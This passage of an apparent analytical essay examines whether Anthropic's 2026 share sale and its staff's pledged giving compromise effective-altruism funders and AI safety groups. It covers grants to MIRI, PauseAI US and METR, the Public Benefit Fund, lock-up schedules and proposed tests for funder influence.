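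Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead. The piece appeared on 19 November, the week Anthropic's shares began trading.

The first of these arguments is about interests. The second is about beliefs, so it would hold even if nobody in the movement owned shares. Some people think a future run by AI could be good if the AIs were wise or happy enough, which gives them less reason to stop the companies building them. But this explains what the funders do only if the people who choose the grants hold the view Williams describes, and many of them took up AI safety because they were afraid that AI would kill everyone.

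Williams's essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that the Center for AI Safety publishes. Open Philanthropy had given the Center about $10 million. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has written in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. So a past grantee of the movement's largest funder is publishing some of the harshest criticism of the movement. This counts against the theory that the money keeps people quiet, though a group that still needed the funder's money might be more careful.

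### Why pause campaigners go without grants

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbies to halt the training of more powerful models. In 2023 she argued that many EA institutions didn't want to fund public campaigns for a pause because doing so could weaken their influence with the AI companies. She later accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The article disclosed that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

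If Elmore is right that funders want access to AI companies, they would be gentle with all of them, but if they are protecting their shares, they would be gentle mainly with Anthropic. The history fits the first explanation better. Open Philanthropy was already trying to influence an AI company from the inside in 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, four years before Anthropic existed.

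A grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, whose head had sat on Anthropic's board, explained the team's choices differently. Speaking for himself, he said he had thought since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. He wanted people who were sure of this to say so loudly and often, because he saw a lack of political will as the biggest obstacle. But he thought public argument was only a small part of the job. He credited most of the concrete progress, such as chip export controls and the companies' own safety policies, to a few dozen people who had worked for years, mostly out of public view.

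This is a coherent reason to prefer think tanks to protests, and it doesn't depend on anyone owning shares. But if political will is missing, one might expect a funder with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend much of it on building that will. And most of his examples of progress are measures that Anthropic supports or already follows, so a critic will think they prove her point.

The donors' own preferences matter too. Good Ventures told the team that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. The team said it could usually find other donors for such work, and that good projects were scarcer than money. This reluctance has no obvious connection to Anthropic, but it shows that Moskovitz and Tuna can withhold their money from a whole type of campaign without instructing any grantee.

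One critic inside the movement estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, which would leave few other sources of money for a project it disliked. The grantmaker rejected that figure, especially for AI policy. The figure is now out of date, since about a fifth of the money Coefficient directed in 2025 came from other donors. In October of that year, Coefficient itself called for more funders of AI safety who could "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

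None of this explains why PauseAI US in particular didn't get a grant. Coefficient may have thought the group was ineffective, or that protests would backfire. It could settle part of the argument by publishing its reasons for turning down pause campaigns, but few funders do that, and some applicants prefer to keep the reasons private.

### Who pays for campaigns to stop AI

The available grant figures support part of Elmore's complaint.

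| Group | What it wants | From Open Philanthropy or Coefficient | From others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | An international halt to work on superintelligence | About $7.7 million in 2020, for research | About $1.6 million in matching funds from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and the public wants it | About $1.2 million in 2015 | $665 million, mostly from Vitalik Buterin |
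| PauseAI US | A pause in training more powerful models | Nothing, according to Elmore | Totals not widely reported |

MIRI is the most revealing case because its work changed. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) supported it when it was mainly doing mathematical research. MIRI turned to public campaigning a few years later, and Coefficient does not seem to have announced a comparable grant since. Elmore would predict this, but Open Philanthropy had expressed doubts about MIRI's research as early as 2016, so it may have had other reasons to stop.

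Tallinn's funding is evidence against this charge. His fund offered to match gifts to MIRI, which wants the whole AI industry to stop. If MIRI succeeded, his Anthropic shares would lose much of their value. The sum is less than 5% of what the fund gave away in 2025, but it is the clearest example of a shareholder funding work against his own investment.

Campaigners for a ban can also manage without Coefficient's money. The Future of Life Institute received more from Buterin's gift than Coefficient has given any AI safety group, and it makes grants of its own. Small groups like PauseAI US may struggle, but the cause has a very rich backer with no need to please Anthropic's shareholders.

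Even so, Elmore's description of Coefficient's priorities is broadly right. Its largest AI grants have gone to three research groups, Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI. It has made no comparable grant to a campaign for a pause. It is unclear whether Anthropic has anything to do with these priorities.

### Where the groups and Anthropic disagree

Several groups have publicly contradicted Anthropic since 2025, which they should have avoided if the money kept them quiet. In its reviews, METR disputed how well Anthropic could show that its models were safe. The sponsors of SB 53 sought mandatory outside audits, which Anthropic had left out of its own proposal. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute want a halt or a ban, while Dario Amodei opposes a general pause.

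Independent commentators close to the safety community have been blunter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly and played down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, so the company was willing to slow down a little on its own.

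These disputes would be stronger evidence against this criticism if the grantees had told Anthropic to stop training more powerful models, which is the demand Elmore cares about most. It is hard to find a large Coefficient grantee that has done so. Anthropic invited METR to review its risk reports, and it can carry on even if METR calls one inadequate.

Karnofsky described the milder approach when he explained Anthropic's revised safety policy in early 2026, saying he favoured measures that help "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". His critics call this motivated reasoning, and they have grounds for suspicion because of his family's fortune. But he also argued for working with AI companies when he ran Open Philanthropy. His views may have led him to Anthropic, and his stake in the company may now make those views harder to change.

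### How much of the new money is certain

Anthropic's share sale makes this criticism more important, because its employees may soon be among the largest donors to the groups that criticise the company. The sums cited range from the value of shares already transferred to a calculation in a blog post.

| Source | Value at the $83 offer price | How firm it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but to a company it owns |
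| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | A promise that the founders can withdraw |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | Perhaps $100 billion | Firm only once the shares reach a charity |
| Giving from AI wealth as a whole | At least $37 billion a year | A projection |

Anthropic doesn't publish the employees' total, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to the new fund and said that the fund, the founders' pledge and the employees' gifts would together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. If 5% is worth $70 billion, 20% is worth about $281 billion. Subtracting the fund and the founders' $112 billion leaves about $99 billion from employees. Because the 20% is approximate, the employees' total could easily be $70 billion or $130 billion.

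About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its matching programme, in which the company adds its own shares to their gifts. The programme cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025. Once an employee has given shares to a charity or a donor-advised fund, nobody can take them back, but US law sets no deadline for a donor-advised fund to pass the money on. Some employees, including Amodei, have also signed the Giving What We Can pledge, which is not legally binding.

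The timing of employees' donations depends on the lock-up, the period after a share sale when insiders must hold on to their stock. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the dates. Directors, officers, and current and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. More batches, which include other investors' shares, follow from 15 December to 2 February. A much larger batch of 1.7 billion shares follows just after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. Nonprofits are therefore looking to next spring for donations, although staff have had some cash since February 2026, when Anthropic let them sell up to $6 billion of shares.

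### The Public Benefit Fund

The fund may be the least restrictive of the commitments, though it looks like the firmest. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compared Anthropic's announcement on 18 October with the prospectus the company filed eight days later. Anthropic first said the transfer still needed stockholders' approval, then said in the prospectus that it had contributed 846,840,960 shares, without mentioning a vote. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and for now Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out and to whom. No rule requires the fund to give away a particular amount by a particular date.

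Anthropic said that none of the equity in the fund would go to lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. That promise is in the announcement but not in the prospectus, so investors and the public have only the company's word for it. The fund could also pay for a nonprofit's research, which would free the nonprofit's other money for lobbying, much as Anthropic's restricted gift did for Public First Action.

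If Anthropic keeps the promise in spirit, groups on both sides of this argument, those that lobby for light rules and those that lobby for a pause, will probably find it hard to get money from the fund. The example Anthropic gave was help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, possibly through direct payments.

The fund does create an unusually direct link between Anthropic's share price and charitable giving. The board may add up to 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the price rises by 50%, starting from the offer price, if the rise lasts. The first threshold is therefore $124.50. At that price the fund's original shares would be worth $105 billion and an extra 2% would add about $42 billion, so a 50% rise could more than double the fund's value. A charity that relied on grants from this fund would depend on Anthropic in the way Bass said METR did. His argument about METR relied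 on several indirect steps and a donor list that didn't support it.

### What is likely to reach safety groups

According to Pollard, the projection of $37 billion a year comes from a blog post in May by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, which estimated how much the leading US AI firms' valuations could add to charitable giving. That figure is a tenth of the $370 billion in new charitable assets that Alexander Berger has discussed. If donors gave away only 5% of those assets a year, as private foundations must, the total would be $18.5 billion a year.

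A good part of this wealth comes from OpenAI, whose foundation owns 26% of the company. The foundation's trustees may have a reason to go easy on OpenAI, but they have none in Anthropic's case.

Most of the money will probably go to causes other than AI safety, or arrive late. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends health charities, to $1 billion. The Treasury Secretary said at least one of Anthropic's founders plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan of Inside Philanthropy told Transformer that the very rich often give little at first because they are busy, but he expected Anthropic's people to follow through eventually.

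If Anthropic's founders, staff and fund gave away half of the $281 billion over 20 years, and a fifth of that went to AI safety, safety groups would get about $1.4 billion a year. That is more than the $1 billion or so that Coefficient expects to commit to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026. All three assumptions are guesses. If only a twentieth went to safety, the groups would get $350 million a year, still ten times what Tallinn's fund gave in 2025.

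So even under a pessimistic forecast, people at Anthropic would be important donors to the field. Transformer expects the money to favour groups that do evaluations, alignment research and moderate policy work, and thinks PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to get much of it. That seems right, since most people who think Anthropic should stop wouldn't work there.

The groups have different rules about accepting money from AI companies and their staff. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually stricter. The Tarbell Center turned down gifts from any employee of a company developing frontier AI, while Epoch AI took money from the companies themselves. The Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from such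 employees. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviews.

### Telling the two charges apart

Bass's theory predicts that calls for regulation will get louder as Anthropic grows, because fear of AI creates demand for evaluators and for rules that suit the company. Elmore's theory predicts that they will get quieter, because stricter rules would threaten a bigger fortune.

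Anthropic's and Moskovitz's calls for AI safety measures have so far grown stronger as the company's value has risen. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, when it asked for transparency rules and chip controls. By July it was worth more than twice as much and wanted governments to be able to block the release of dangerous models. Moskovitz called for a slowdown on the day the company's shares began trading. But AI systems also became much more capable and more alarming in those months, which would have led to stronger calls regardless of who owned the shares.

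How much groups campaign is also a poor test, and what they ask for matters more, because both charges could be true at once. An Anthropic shareholder would gain if groups campaigned loudly for rules the company already follows and said little about a pause.

| What might happen | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| Groups with Anthropic donors push for rules that Anthropic already meets and its rivals don't | The money serves Anthropic |
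| The same groups drop demands for limits on training that they used to make | The money makes them too soft |
| A group loses grants soon after it calls for a pause | The money makes them too soft |
| They attack OpenAI for conduct they excuse at Anthropic | Either charge, or both |
| Coefficient or Anthropic's staff give a large sum to a pause campaign | Neither charge |

Researchers could use the lock-up to test some of this, because Anthropic fixed the rules for releasing the shares before it knew what its models would do in 2027. They could count how often each group criticises Anthropic and OpenAI in the year before the main share releases and the year after. If groups that accept gifts from Anthropic's staff become gentler on Anthropic but not on OpenAI, and groups that refuse such gifts don't, the money would be the most likely explanation. The test could still miss groups that softened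 early in the hope of a gift, and groups that refuse the money may differ in other ways.

It would also miss an effect that can occur without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten groups have $2 million each, and two of them campaign for a pause. The pause campaigners have 20% of the money. If Anthropic's employees then give $20 million to the other eight, the pause campaigners' share falls to 10%, even if no group changes what it says. Legislators and reporters would hear less about a pause because the other groups could hire more people to talk to them. Researchers looking for this effect should compare the budgets of the two kinds of group rather than their statements.
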